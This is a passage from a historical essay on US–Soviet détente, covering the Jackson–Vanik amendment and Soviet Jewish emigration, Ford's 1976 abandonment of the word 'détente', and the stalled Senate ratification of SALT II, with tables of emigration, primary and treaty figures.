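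Kissinger wrote that "we have been assured" that Soviet officials would not dismiss or demote people for applying to leave. They would also handle applications in order of receipt, without regard to religion or profession, and the exit tax would remain suspended. He gave no figure for emigration and only assumed that it would rise promptly from the 1973 level until it matched the number of applicants.

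Jackson's reply set a benchmark of 60,000 visas a year as "a minimum standard of initial compliance" and said he understood the president would use the same figure. That was more than 70 per cent above the 1973 level, when about 34,800 people left. He also expected Soviet officials to stop requiring adult applicants to get their parents' permission, and to let people who had handled secrets leave within three years of their last access to them. Kissinger's letter promised only that Jackson's points would be "among the considerations" when the president decided on a waiver. Jackson could therefore present 60,000 as an agreed minimum even though Kissinger could deny that anyone had agreed to it.

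The Ford administration and Jackson were soon contradicting each other in public. Ford's press secretary announced that Moscow had not pledged to let any specific number of Jews emigrate, and Jackson promptly repeated his figure of 60,000, according to JTA's *Ford Stresses That the USSR Has Not Pledged to Allow a Specific*. Jackson had denied that 60,000 was a quota. He expected more people to leave because he said over 130,000 were already waiting, according to JTA's *First Effects on USSR Emigration Not Expected to Be Felt*.

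The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, rejected both versions. On 26 October in Moscow he handed Kissinger a letter stating that the Soviet government had given no assurances and that the published exchange created a "distorted impression", according to JTA's *Gromyko Repudiates Letter of Understanding Between Kissinger and Jackson on Soviet Emigration*. Kissinger did not disclose the letter, but he warned the Senate Finance Committee on 3 December that Moscow would disown any claim of a government-to-government deal. The Soviet news agency Tass published the letter on 18 December, two days before Congress finished its session, and Congress still passed the trade bill.

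### The Stevenson limit and the Soviet refusal

Meanwhile, Congress was restricting credit to the Soviet Union in a separate bill that renewed the Export-Import Bank's powers. An amendment by Senator Adlai Stevenson III, an Illinois Democrat, capped new lending to the Soviets at $300 million over four years unless Congress approved more, and it restricted support for energy projects.

Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, brought up the new credit ceiling with Kissinger over breakfast on the day Tass published the letter. Dobrynin (1974), in *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger*, describes telling him that $75 million a year was "next to nothing" between two such large countries. The Soviet Union had been able to borrow without any special ceiling since 1972, so the new law left it worse off. Kissinger telephoned his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, to ask whether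 the restriction was real, then shouted at him for not raising it sooner. He admitted to Dobrynin that the administration had concentrated on Jackson and neglected the credit bill. Kissinger may have exaggerated his surprise to placate the ambassador, but the admission was embarrassing enough to be believable.

Kissinger suggested that Ford threaten a veto, but Ford signed both bills. Kissinger later explained that a veto would have cut off credits for American trade with the whole world, and that the Soviet Union would have received nothing instead of $300 million.

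On 14 January 1975 Kissinger announced at a news conference that Moscow would not bring the 1972 agreement into force (*The Department of State Bulletin*, 1975). The Soviet government objected that the agreement had promised MFN without conditions and that the new law interfered in its domestic affairs. It also warned that it would repudiate any report by Ford that he had received Soviet assurances. This made a waiver impossible, because the law required such a report. Moscow had been willing to describe its emigration practices to Kissinger in private, but it would not let an American president certify them to Congress. Kissinger told reporters that he had resisted the word "assurance" throughout, although his October letter had used the verb "assure".

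The credit limit was a separate cause of the refusal, and contemporaries disagreed about how much it mattered. Kissinger called it "undoubtedly an important factor". Watts suspected that Moscow would never have raised the emigration issue if Congress had offered $1 billion in credits. In *Record of a Conversation with Vice President of the United States*, Dobrynin (1975) reports Kissinger's account of a visit from a Jackson aide who proposed raising the ceiling to $1 billion. Kissinger had replied that this alone might not satisfy Moscow, and Dobrynin confirmed that it would not.

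Gromyko's letter supports Dobrynin on this point, since Gromyko disowned the assurances nearly two months before Congress completed the credit bill. Soviet leaders seem to have resented the public condition from the start. The credit limit then removed much of what they would have gained by accepting it. Jackson blamed Moscow alone, accusing it of "an egregious Soviet breach of good faith", according to JTA's *Jackson Reaffirms Justification for Linking U.S.-Soviet Trade with Russian Emigration Practices*.

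### What happened to emigration

*A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union* (Tolts 2021) gives annual figures for Jews and their relatives who left. The totals below are the sums of its figures for each destination. Other counts differ slightly, especially for 1989.

| Year | Emigrants (thousands) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1.0 | SALT talks continue |
| 1971 | 13.1 | Brezhnev relaxes emigration quotas |
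| 1972 | 31.7 | Moscow summit; exit tax; trade agreement |
| 1973 | 34.8 | Brezhnev visits the United States; House passes the amendment in December |
| 1974 | 20.6 | Kissinger and Jackson exchange letters; Congress passes the Trade Act |
| 1975 | 13.2 | Moscow rejects the trade terms; Helsinki Final Act |
| 1976 | 14.3 | Ford drops the word "détente" |
| 1977 | 16.8 | Carter takes office |
| 1978 | 28.9 | SALT II talks continue |
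| 1979 | 51.4 | Carter and Brezhnev sign SALT II; Soviet troops enter Afghanistan in December |
| 1980 | 21.5 | Carter asks the Senate to delay SALT II |
| 1981 | 9.5 | Reagan takes office |
| 1982 | 2.7 | Brezhnev dies |
| 1983 | 1.3 | Soviet negotiators leave the missile talks |
| 1984 | 0.9 | Arms talks remain suspended |
| 1985 | 1.2 | Gorbachev becomes Soviet leader |
| 1986 | 0.9 | Reykjavik summit |
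| 1987 | 8.2 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty |
| 1988 | 19.0 | Senate approves the INF Treaty |
| 1989 | 69.5 | Communist governments fall in eastern Europe |
| 1990 | 200.2 | New US–Soviet trade agreement; waiver in December |

Kissinger argued that the amendment backfired. In a San Francisco speech, he said Congress had "deprived us of economic levers and sharply reduced Soviet emigration", according to JTA's *Kissinger*. He credited quiet diplomacy with the earlier increase. Emigration did fall by more than 60 per cent between 1973 and 1975, but two-thirds of that drop came in 1974, before the amendment was law and while Kissinger was still negotiating. Soviet officials may have been reacting to the House's vote for the amendment in December 1973. The Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 may also have contributed. The number going to Israel halved in 1974, while the much smaller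 number going elsewhere more than doubled, which suggests some people had become less willing to settle in Israel.

The 1975 figure may also reflect American advice. Dobrynin reports that on 15 January, the day after the refusal became public, Kissinger and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller advised Moscow not to increase emigration for the time being. They thought an increase would encourage the opponents of détente, and they wanted steady numbers so that the White House could tell Congress that trade and emigration were unconnected. Dobrynin is the only source here for this advice, and an ambassador has reasons to make his hosts sound cooperative. If his account is accurate, American officials were discouraging an increase that both sides in Washington said they wanted.

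By 1979 emigration was well above its earlier peak, with the amendment still in force, which is evidence against the idea that the law did lasting damage. JTA's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations* reports supporters' stronger claim that the law was instrumental in freeing many tens of thousands of Jews because it proved American commitment to free emigration. But the law was also in force in 1986, when the total fell below 1,000. The exit tax is better evidence for the supporters. Soviet officials stopped collecting it soon after Jackson and Vanik introduced their legislation, when Moscow still expected to receive MFN and had something to lose. The threat of the amendment may have achieved more than the amendment did after Congress enacted it.

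The state of US–Soviet relations fits the emigration figures best, though the fit is loose. Brezhnev relaxed the quotas in 1971 to improve relations with the West, according to The Forward. Emigration peaked in the year of SALT II, almost stopped during the confrontation of the early 1980s and recovered in the year of the INF Treaty. But only about 900 people left in 1986, although Reagan and Gorbachev had already held two summits. The National Conference on Soviet Jewry, an American advocacy group, concluded that Soviet leaders had decided to cut emigration in the summer of 1979, according to JTA's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration*. If so, the decline began months before the invasion of Afghanistan and cannot have been a response to the American reaction to it.

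Annual emigration totals don't show why Soviet leaders let more or fewer Jews leave. In the late 1970s they wanted both an arms treaty and better trade terms, and allowing more emigration could have helped with either. In 1990 Gorbachev needed Western credit and signed a new trade agreement, but he was also loosening controls on Soviet life more broadly. President George Bush issued the first Soviet waiver on 29 December 1990, after some 200,000 people had left that year. The amendment may have given Gorbachev one more reason to let them go, but nobody knows how many would have left if Congress had granted MFN without conditions in 1973.

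### China and the yearly renewals

The waiver worked for governments willing to accept it. Romania received one in April 1975, Hungary in 1978 and China in October 1979. Jackson himself supported MFN for China. He wanted a counterweight to Moscow, and Willkie notes that he also saw a long-term American interest in good relations with a country of China's size. For ten years Congress renewed China's status with almost no debate.

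In June 1989 Chinese troops killed pro-democracy demonstrators around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. China's emigration policy had not changed, so section 402 offered no grounds for withdrawing MFN. But it guaranteed Congress a yearly chance to debate China, which critics used from 1990 to raise religious freedom, forced labour, arms sales and the trade deficit. The House voted to disapprove the waiver in 1990, 1991 and 1992, but the Senate never did. Both houses passed bills to attach new human rights and trade conditions to renewal, but Bush vetoed them in March and September 1992. Willkie argues that many members voted for conditions because they expected a veto, which would spare them blame for any damage to trade.

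President Bill Clinton then adopted the critics' approach. In May 1993 he issued an executive order that made the 1994 renewal of China's trade status depend on "overall, significant progress" on human rights, including the treatment of prisoners and the protection of Tibet's heritage. Carrying out the threat would have been costly, because the United States bought more than 30 per cent of China's exports and American companies had a large stake in the trade. The Soviet market had mattered little to them in the 1970s. In May 1994 Clinton conceded that China had not made enough progress, but he renewed its status anyway and ended the link to human rights.

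Clinton could withdraw his own condition without Congress, but the one in the Trade Act could be removed only by law. The yearly renewals therefore continued until Congress voted for permanent normal trade relations, the newer name for permanent MFN status. The House approved the change in May 2000 by 237 votes to 197, and the Senate in September by 83 to 15. It took effect in January 2002, after China had joined the World Trade Organization (WTO).

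### Russia and the Magnitsky exchange

Russia waited longer for release from the amendment, although it had met the original demand for free emigration, as Clinton certified in September 1994. The certification gave Russia normal tariffs but left it subject to the amendment and to reports twice a year. Members of Congress used the amendment as leverage on other issues. The Nation mentions Russian opposition to the Iraq War and a dispute over frozen chicken.

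After Russia joined the WTO in 2012, American exporters stood to lose if Congress kept the amendment in force against Russia. WTO members must give one another MFN unconditionally, and a country that refuses cannot claim the new member's trade concessions. Congress exempted Russia in December 2012, by 365 votes to 43 in the House and 92 to 4 in the Senate. The same law included the Magnitsky Act, which barred certain Russian officials from the United States and froze their American assets. The act was named after Sergei Magnitsky, who had exposed a large tax fraud and died in a Moscow jail. Because these sanctions applied to individuals and did not change tariffs, Congress could keep pressing Russia on human rights without harming trade. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Congress suspended Russia's normal trade status.

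The amendment is still law. At the end of 2023 it applied to eight countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment and Permanent Normal Trade Relations* (2023). They include Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. American administrations have certified these three as compliant since 1997, and much of their Jewish population has since left. Bills to release them from the amendment have failed in committee since the early 2000s. Senators from both parties introduced another in November 2025, according to *Daines, Risch, Murphy, Shaheen Introduce Bill to Increase American Prosperity* (2025), from Senator Daines's office.

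Repeal is difficult partly because these countries already receive normal tariffs from year to year, so few American businesses press hard for it. Some human rights advocates also want to keep the leverage. A president can suspend the condition but needs a majority in both houses to abolish it, and legislators can demand something new in return. A foreign government that does what Congress originally asked therefore cannot be sure that Congress will lift the condition.

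## Why did Ford stop saying "détente" in 1976?

On 1 March 1976, in a television interview in Miami, President Ford said, "I don't use the word 'détente' any more." He suggested that the United States should talk to the Soviet Union and China to relax tensions while following a policy of "peace through strength". Florida's Republican primary was eight days away. Ronald Reagan, a former governor of California, was challenging Ford for the party's presidential nomination and attacking détente. The pressure on Ford came from Republican primary voters rather than Congress, and those voters were a smaller and more conservative group than the electorate as a whole.

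### What made Ford vulnerable

Ford had never won a national election, because Nixon had appointed him vice president in 1973. As president he kept Kissinger as secretary of state and continued détente. *Making Foreign Policy at the Grassroots* (Brenes 2014) cites a national survey from late 1975 that used a scale from 1, most open to agreements with the Soviet Union, to 7, completely opposed. Americans saw Ford as more open to agreements than they were, placing themselves at 3.9, Congress at 3.3 and Ford at 2.9.

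Hawks already disliked the Vladivostok accord of November 1974, which let each side keep 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, with MIRVs on up to 1,320 missiles. In April 1975 North Vietnamese troops captured Saigon, the South Vietnamese capital. Two disputes that summer let critics object to détente on moral as well as strategic grounds.

The first concerned Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, the novelist who had described the Soviet labour camps and whom Moscow expelled in 1974. On 30 June 1975 he spoke in Washington to the AFL-CIO union federation. Ford was due to meet Brezhnev a month later, and he took Kissinger's advice not to receive Solzhenitsyn. An essay from the Hoover Institution defends Kissinger, arguing that working relations with Moscow could achieve more than publicly embracing its best-known critic. The snub angered both conservatives and trade unionists. Frank Barnett, a hawkish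 speaker, complained that organised labour had given Solzhenitsyn a forum when the Republican White House had not.

The second dispute followed on 1 August, when Ford signed the Helsinki Final Act. The 35 signatories accepted Europe's existing frontiers as inviolable and promised to respect human rights. The act was a political declaration, so Ford did not need the Senate's consent and his opponents could not vote it down. Many Americans with roots in eastern Europe thought he had endorsed Soviet rule there. President Profiles' *Gerald R Ford Foreign affairs* reports comparisons with Munich in 1938, when Britain and France gave way to Hitler. Dissidents later held their governments to the human rights promises, but this did little to help Ford in 1976.

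Ford was attacked over Angola by both doves and hawks. The Soviet Union and Cuba backed one party in the country's civil war, and the United States secretly paid two others. On 19 December 1975 the Senate voted to end the American money, and the House agreed on 27 January 1976, according to *Editorial Note*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian. Ford protested but signed the bill, which also funded the armed forces. Hawks then blamed him for the Soviet side's victory, even though doves in Congress had stopped him from resisting it.

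Ford had dismissed his secretary of defense, James Schlesinger, in November 1975 and replaced him with Donald Rumsfeld, the White House chief of staff. Schlesinger had argued for bigger defense budgets and doubted Kissinger's approach to arms control, so many hawks read the dismissal as a victory for Kissinger. In the same reshuffle, Ford took away Kissinger's second job, as national security adviser, and gave it to Brent Scowcroft.

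### The word and the policy

Reagan declared his candidacy that November and at first campaigned mainly on government spending. Polls gave him little reason to focus on foreign policy. In a survey of Illinois Republicans for his campaign, Brenes reports, 7 per cent called foreign policy the most important issue and 38 per cent chose the economy. But the economy was recovering, and Reagan narrowly lost the first primary, in New Hampshire. In Florida he emphasised foreign policy more. A press profile in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library quotes him complaining that détente had become a "one-way street".

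The day after Ford's interview, reporters questioned his press secretary, Ron Nessen, at length about the change. In a transcript from the White House (1976), Nessen denied any connection with the primaries and said that "the policy remains unchanged". He pointed out that Ford had already said in August 1975 that he wished for a simple English substitute. Ford had also told NBC on 9 November, before Reagan entered the race, that he was not sure détente was the best word, which partly supports Nessen's account. But when a reporter asked why the president had abandoned the word in the middle of the primary season, Nessen answered only that someone had asked Ford about it. Time's *Taking Semantic Cover* treated the decision as a response to the campaign.

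Nessen also cited a late-December Harris poll of 1,394 adults, in which 62 per cent favoured looking for areas of agreement with Russia and China. He said other polls found less support when the question used the word "détente". On these figures, Ford could expect to drop the word without giving up a policy that most adults supported. But the poll covered all adults, and when a reporter asked how many of the 62 per cent were Republicans, Nessen did not know.

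The new phrase also suggested continuity. In Chicago later that month, Ford described "peace through strength" as the post-war policy that both Dwight Eisenhower and his Democratic opponent, Adlai Stevenson, had supported.

Reagan replied on national television on 31 March. He said Washington was dropping the word "but keeping the policy", as Nessen had also said. *Text of Governor Ronald Reagan's Nationwide Television Address* (Reagan, 1976) combined Ford's troubles into one accusation. Reagan said the United States had become "Number Two" in military power, and asked whether this was why Ford had refused to invite Solzhenitsyn and had gone to Helsinki to put a "stamp of approval on Russia's enslavement of the captive nations". He said Schlesinger had lost his job for trying to tell the truth, and that in Angola the government had given one side enough help "to encourage it to fight and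 die" but too little to win.

Reagan was right that the Soviet Union had more missiles, and larger ones, but he left out the weapons in which the United States led. According to the Hoover Institution essay, the United States led eleven to one in nuclear weapons carried by bombers in 1977. Reagan also quoted Kissinger as saying that his job was to negotiate "the most acceptable second-best position available", but Kissinger denied having said it.

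### The primaries and the platform

| Date | State | Ford | Reagan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | New Hampshire | 49% | 48% |
| 9 March | Florida | 53% | 47% |
| 16 March | Illinois | 59% | 40% |
| 23 March | North Carolina | 46% | 52% |
| 1 May | Texas | about one-third | about two-thirds |

Ford won the Florida primary eight days after he stopped saying "détente," but there is no evidence that the two were connected. The recovering economy probably helped him more. Reagan beat him in North Carolina two weeks later and then won every delegate at stake in Texas.

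Foreign policy helped Reagan, though détente was only part of it. He got at least as much applause for opposing talks on handing the Panama Canal to Panama. Brenes stresses the role of places that depended on military spending. In Cumberland County, North Carolina, home to much of the Fort Bragg army base, Reagan won by 1,963 votes to 1,225, a wider margin than in the state as a whole. But Ford carried neighbouring Moore County, so being near the base did not guarantee Reagan a win. In Texas, Democrats and independents could vote in the Republican primary, and many chose Reagan.

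The best evidence on whether the new vocabulary worked is a California poll from late May, after Ford had used it for nearly three months. Reagan led Ford by 33 percentage points on which of them would improve foreign policy. Reagan's pollster conducted the poll in Reagan's home state, which probably inflated the gap. Even so, it provides no evidence that "peace through strength" had won over the people Ford was trying to reach.

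Neither Ford nor Reagan had a secure majority when the Republican convention met in Kansas City in August. Reagan's supporters proposed adding a plank titled "Morality in Foreign Policy" to the party platform. In it, they praised Solzhenitsyn as a "great beacon of human courage and morality", rejected "undue concessions" and secret agreements, and wrote that accords such as Helsinki must not take away the hope of freedom. Kissinger wanted to fight the plank. Ford also resented this rebuke of his record, but he let it pass because his campaign managers feared that losing a vote on it would unsettle wavering delegates. The plank still included the phrase "pursuing détente", although Ford had stopped using the word in March.

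The next night Ford won the nomination by 1,187 votes to 1,070, only 57 more than he needed. *The Nitze Scenario* notes that Jimmy Carter, the Democratic nominee, then repeated several of Reagan's criticisms. In a televised debate in October, Ford defended the Helsinki agreement by saying that there was no Soviet domination of eastern Europe, and he spent days trying to explain the remark. He narrowly lost the election.

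### Did the primary stop SALT II?

SALT II stalled in the same months, and some accounts blame the campaign. EBSCO's *SALT II Is Signed* says the Ford administration backed away from the talks because it faced re-election. Records of meetings in January 1976, before the New Hampshire primary, show that the talks were already in trouble over two weapons that the Vladivostok accord had left unsettled.

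The Pentagon believed that the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, could reach the United States, and wanted to count it under the ceiling of 2,400. Soviet leaders insisted it was a medium-range aircraft. The two governments also disagreed about the cruise missile, a small pilotless jet that carries a warhead. The United States was about five years ahead in this technology, and Moscow wanted tight limits on it. Neither government could easily verify a cruise missile's range, or tell from a test on land whether the same missile was also deployed at sea.

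Ford wanted a treaty, and told the National Security Council on 19 January that "no agreement is the worst possibility," according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*. He expected a "tough political atmosphere" but thought he could win if the terms were defensible. Rumsfeld replied that a bad agreement would be worse than none and that any treaty would have a hard time in Congress. Kissinger thought the problem was mainly presentation, because he believed the agreement would not limit any American programme.

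Kissinger met Brezhnev in Moscow two days later. Brezhnev again refused to count the Backfire and gave its combat radius as 2,200 kilometres, less than half the CIA's estimate. Scowcroft sent Ford a report from Kissinger, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, recommending a separate five-year deal. It would allow the Soviets about 250 Backfires and the Americans about 25 surface ships with 10 to 15 cruise missile launchers each. Kissinger proposed the deal to Brezhnev that evening.

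Several hours later the National Security Council met in Washington to discuss the plan, and the Pentagon's representatives attacked it. The minutes accompany Scowcroft's (1976) memorandum, *Talking Points for Today's NSC Meeting on SALT*. Admiral James Holloway, the head of the Navy, said the Navy had no programme for putting these missiles on surface ships and would have only six suitable ships by 1982, or perhaps 10 to 15 if the effort got the highest priority. Ford said he was "dumbfounded", because the Defense Department had accepted an earlier option that counted such ships. William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, called the exchange "a very poor trade" and said it ought to be 250 ships for 25 bombers.

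The Pentagon had a point, because permission to arm ships that the Navy had no plans to arm was a weak return for 250 real bombers. Kissinger defended the deal, as he had defended SALT I, by comparing it with having no deal. He predicted that without a treaty the Soviet Union would build far more than 300 Backfires.

Brezhnev rejected the plan the next day as "absolutely unacceptable", but the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that he made a counter-offer. He would give a written assurance that the Backfire would not acquire intercontinental range. He would also lower the ceiling of 2,400 by 100 or more if the United States gave up cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres on land and on surface ships. The two men also agreed on a definition of a heavy missile, which American negotiators had failed to get in 1972.

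Clements had told Ford the day before that the United States had no programme for land-based cruise missiles either. Brezhnev was therefore asking the United States to give up two kinds of weapon it was not yet building. American officials wanted to remain able to build both, partly for use in Europe, and did not trust Soviet figures for the Backfire.

In February Ford proposed signing the Vladivostok limits and postponing most of the argument over both weapons. Gromyko had already told Kissinger that postponement was out of the question, and Brezhnev rejected the proposal in March. Kissinger still hoped for a treaty, according to *Blow to detente* (The Press, 1976). Minutes in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library show that the National Security Council reviewed the January offers again on 30 July, but the talks did not recover before the election.

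The primary made the deadlock harder for Ford to break, though it did not cause it. Accepting anything close to Brezhnev's terms would have meant overruling the Pentagon only months after he dismissed Schlesinger, with Reagan ready to exploit any dissent. Rumsfeld had warned him in January that "the only fall guy in this is you". A president without a challenger might have taken the risk, but he would still have needed 67 votes in the Senate, where Jackson would have led the opposition.

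Ford later blamed both the Defense Department's attitude and the political climate of 1976. Kissinger complained in his memoir *Years of Renewal* (1999) that Rumsfeld had obstructed the talks, but conceded that Rumsfeld had seen the conservative backlash coming sooner than he had. When Carter took office in January 1977, the Vladivostok ceilings had been agreed, but the disputes over the Backfire and the cruise missile were still open.

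## Why did the Senate never vote on SALT II?

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later. He would need 67 votes if all 100 senators voted. On 3 January 1980, shortly after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, he asked the Senate to delay its debate, and the debate never took place. Some participants believe the treaty would soon have passed if the Soviets had not invaded, while others think Carter would have lost the vote anyway.

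### What the treaty limited

SALT II was to last until the end of 1985. It set equal ceilings for both countries, as Jackson's 1972 amendment had called for, except on the largest missiles. The final ceilings below come from *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979), in the F.A.S. Public Interest Report, a newsletter from a scientists' group that favoured arms control.

| What the treaty counted | Limit |
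|---|---|
| Long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981 |
| Missile launchers with MIRVs, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| Missile launchers with MIRVs | 1,200 |
| ICBM launchers with MIRVs | 820 |
| Heavy ICBM launchers | 308 Soviet, no American |

The Soviet Union would have had to retire about 250 launchers and bombers to reach the lower ceiling. The United States was already close to that ceiling. The treaty also froze the number of warheads on each existing type of ICBM, which limited the SS-18, the Soviet heavy missile, to ten. Each country could introduce one new type of ICBM. A separate protocol, due to expire at the end of 1981, barred both countries from deploying land-based or sea-based cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres.

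### The threat to American silos

The opponents' strongest argument concerned the 308 heavy missiles. An attacker would probably aim two warheads at each silo in case one failed or missed. On that assumption:

- The Soviet heavy missiles could carry 308 × 10 = 3,080 warheads.
- Attacking all 1,054 American ICBM silos would take 1,054 × 2 = 2,108 warheads.
- The attacker would have 3,080 − 2,108 = 972 heavy-missile warheads left.

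The Soviet Union would have needed only 211 SS-18s to attack America's missile silos. It would still have had the other 97, up to 512 smaller ICBMs with MIRVs, and its submarines and bombers. The United States could not make the same threat. Its Minuteman missiles carried about 2,100 warheads, and an attack on some 1,400 Soviet silos would have needed 2,800, or two per silo.

*The Nitze Scenario* recounts what Paul Nitze thought might follow such an attack. The president could still use submarines and bombers against Soviet cities, but Moscow would already have evacuated or sheltered the inhabitants, and it would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return. The president's alternative would be to surrender, which Nitze thought very unlikely. He worried more that Soviet leaders would take greater risks in smaller crises, expecting Washington to back down as Moscow had over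 Cuba in 1962.

In March 1977 he wrote to Carter that cutting the number of launchers would increase the danger of nuclear war unless Soviet throw-weight was cut too. If the United States had fewer silos, the same Soviet warheads would have fewer targets to cover.

Supporters replied that silos held only part of the American arsenal. Paul Warnke, Carter's first SALT negotiator, calculated that a Soviet attack would use 2,000 warheads, or 3,000 allowing for failures, and still leave 70 per cent of the American deterrent. When an interviewer for WGBH's television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* put these figures to Nitze, he called them "nonsense" and said Soviet missiles were more reliable than that. But more reliable missiles would only mean that the Soviets needed fewer warheads for the attack, and American submarines would still survive it. The deeper disagreement was over whether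 a president would dare to use the surviving weapons, which could not be settled by calculation.

The treaty's defenders also argued that the silos would be in more danger without it. The SS-18 was big enough to carry more than ten warheads, and with twenty each the 308 missiles would carry 6,160. The main American remedy was the MX, a new ICBM that Carter approved in 1979. Crews would move the missiles among many shelters so that Soviet planners could not tell which ones held them. Nitze had proposed a similar scheme in January 1976. Such a scheme could work only if the Soviet Union lacked the warheads to hit every shelter, so SALT II's limit on warheads made Nitze's own remedy more practical.

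The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* (1979) set out both sides' claims about cost. Defense Secretary Harold Brown estimated that keeping up with an unrestrained Soviet buildup would cost an additional $10 billion to $30 billion over five years. John Lehman, later Reagan's navy secretary, replied that the United States only needed to return to the programme it had before Carter's 1977 cuts.

Both sides relied on intelligence that exaggerated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, as Podvig later found. The opponents' arithmetic was correct, but given the missiles' actual accuracy in 1979, two warheads would not have been enough to destroy a silo.

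### Verification and the Backfire

In early 1979, the United States lost two listening posts near the Soviet border because of the revolution in Iran. Technicians there had recorded the radio signals that Soviet missiles sent back during test flights. Analysts used these signals to work out a missile's payload and how many warheads it released. Satellites could still count silos, so the loss weakened the monitoring of missile design more than of missile numbers.

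The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979) made a similar distinction, without naming the Iranian posts. The committee had high or fairly high confidence that the United States could monitor most of the numerical limits. It found limits on the quality of weapons harder to monitor, and had low confidence in monitoring a few provisions. It expected Moscow to exploit every ambiguity, but concluded that the treaty improved monitoring overall, because without it the Soviet Union could conceal whatever it liked. The White House (1979) said these findings supported its view that the treaty was "adequately verifiable", a phrase the committee had not used.

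Senator John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat and former astronaut, was among those who remained unconvinced, and he eventually opposed the treaty. In November 1977, according to *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* (Platt 1982), he asked for a simple chart showing how well the United States could verify each limit. The administration took about eight months to produce it. A mid-level State Department official then delivered it as the work of technical experts, without the approval of the president or the Joint Chiefs.

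The treaty's ceilings did not cover the Soviet Backfire bomber, which had helped stall the talks in 1976. Slocombe, who had led the Defense Department's SALT staff, writes in *President Carter's Admirable Arms Control Legacy* (2025) that Brezhnev instead gave Carter a personal assurance about the bomber's production rate on the last day before the signing. By early 1984 the Soviet Union had built around 250 Backfires, so leaving them out was roughly equivalent to raising its ceiling by a ninth. But opponents seldom mentioned that the treaty also left out American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory.

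### Carter's losses before the signing

The Senate gave Carter an early warning in March 1977, when it confirmed Warnke as chief negotiator by 58 votes to 40. The 40 votes against him were six more than the opposition would need to defeat a treaty. Nitze testified that Warnke had opposed almost every new strategic weapon. In one confused exchange, Nitze seemed to say that he was a better American than Warnke, though he later said he had misheard the question. Platt blames the White House for failing to campaign for its nominee and hoping instead that the opposition would fade.

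Later that month Secretary of State Cyrus Vance went to Moscow and proposed cuts well below the Vladivostok ceilings, including limits on heavy missiles. The proposal incorporated several of Jackson's ideas. Soviet leaders rejected it, along with a more modest alternative. Critics later used the failed offer as a standard for judging the final treaty.

In June Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber, preferring to put cruise missiles on existing bombers. Nixon had promised the B-1, among other weapons, in return for the Joint Chiefs' support of SALT I. Carter also closed the Minuteman III production line and later decided against deploying the neutron bomb, which kills mainly by radiation. Kreps and colleagues quote Vance's view that the B-1 decision was "politically costly" because opponents treated it as proof that Carter was soft on defence. *The case for proceeding directly to SALT III*, written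 by treaty opponents in The Christian Science Monitor, added that such cuts had deprived the negotiators of their leverage. Slocombe confirms that Carter chose not to use the B-1 or the neutron bomb as a bargaining chip.

The treaties returning the Panama Canal to Panama also took time and political capital. The Senate approved each of them in spring 1978 by 68 votes to 32, one more than Carter needed. Howard Baker of Tennessee, the Senate Republican leader, voted for them. Carter nevertheless intervened in Baker's re-election race that year on behalf of his Democratic opponent, who was attacking Baker for supporting the treaties. Carter would soon need Baker's vote again for SALT II, along with those of the eight to ten moderate Republicans Baker might bring with him.

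Two days after the November 1978 elections, Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, counted the likely Senate votes for SALT II. She concluded that the administration had to keep its existing supporters and win 20 of the 24 undecided senators. The next month Carter announced that he would recognise the People's Republic of China. Moscow showed its displeasure by postponing the Vienna summit. Oyos estimates the delay at three to four months.

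Meanwhile the administration did little to sell the treaty. Officials decided in late 1977 and early 1978 to describe SALT II as a modest step towards a better agreement, SALT III. Platt argues this was a mistake because it drew attention to the treaty's faults and gave liberals little reason to fight for it. To protect the talks, the administration also kept Soviet concessions secret and barred senior Pentagon officials from speaking publicly for the treaty before it reached the Senate. Vance disliked giving speeches. At a closed hearing in October 1977, he knew so few of the details that Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, asked who was in charge of the negotiations.

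### The campaign against the treaty

The opponents were much more active. Nitze and the Committee on the Present Danger had help from the Coalition for Peace Through Strength and other groups, and Platt estimates that the whole campaign cost millions of dollars. In the American Security Council's film *The United States and SALT* (1979), a former supporter of SALT I complained that the government had cancelled, delayed or stretched out every weapons programme it had promised in return for that agreement.

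Polls showed that most Americans liked arms control but knew little about SALT. In a Harris poll in March 1977, 77 per cent favoured a new agreement limiting nuclear missiles and warheads. About a third of the people the Roper Organization questioned that year had never heard of SALT. Opinion of SALT II itself worsened quickly in 1979, according to NBC News/Associated Press polls that Platt collected.

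| 1979 | In favour | Opposed | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 72% | 19% | 8% |
| July | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| September | 43% | 50% | 7% |

Gallup asked only people who knew something about the treaty, and its results suggest a different explanation. Supporters made up 27 per cent of the whole sample in March 1979 and 26 per cent a year later, while opponents rose from 9 to 26 per cent. Few informed supporters seem to have changed their minds, but most of the people who learned about the treaty during that year opposed it, as one would expect if they heard about it mainly from its opponents.

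The share of Americans who told Gallup that the country spent too little on defence also rose, from 32 per cent in 1978 to 51 per cent in 1981. By October 1979, people who wanted the United States to be stronger than the Soviet Union slightly outnumbered those who wanted it to be equal, but SALT II offered equality at best.

### Jackson, Baker and Nunn

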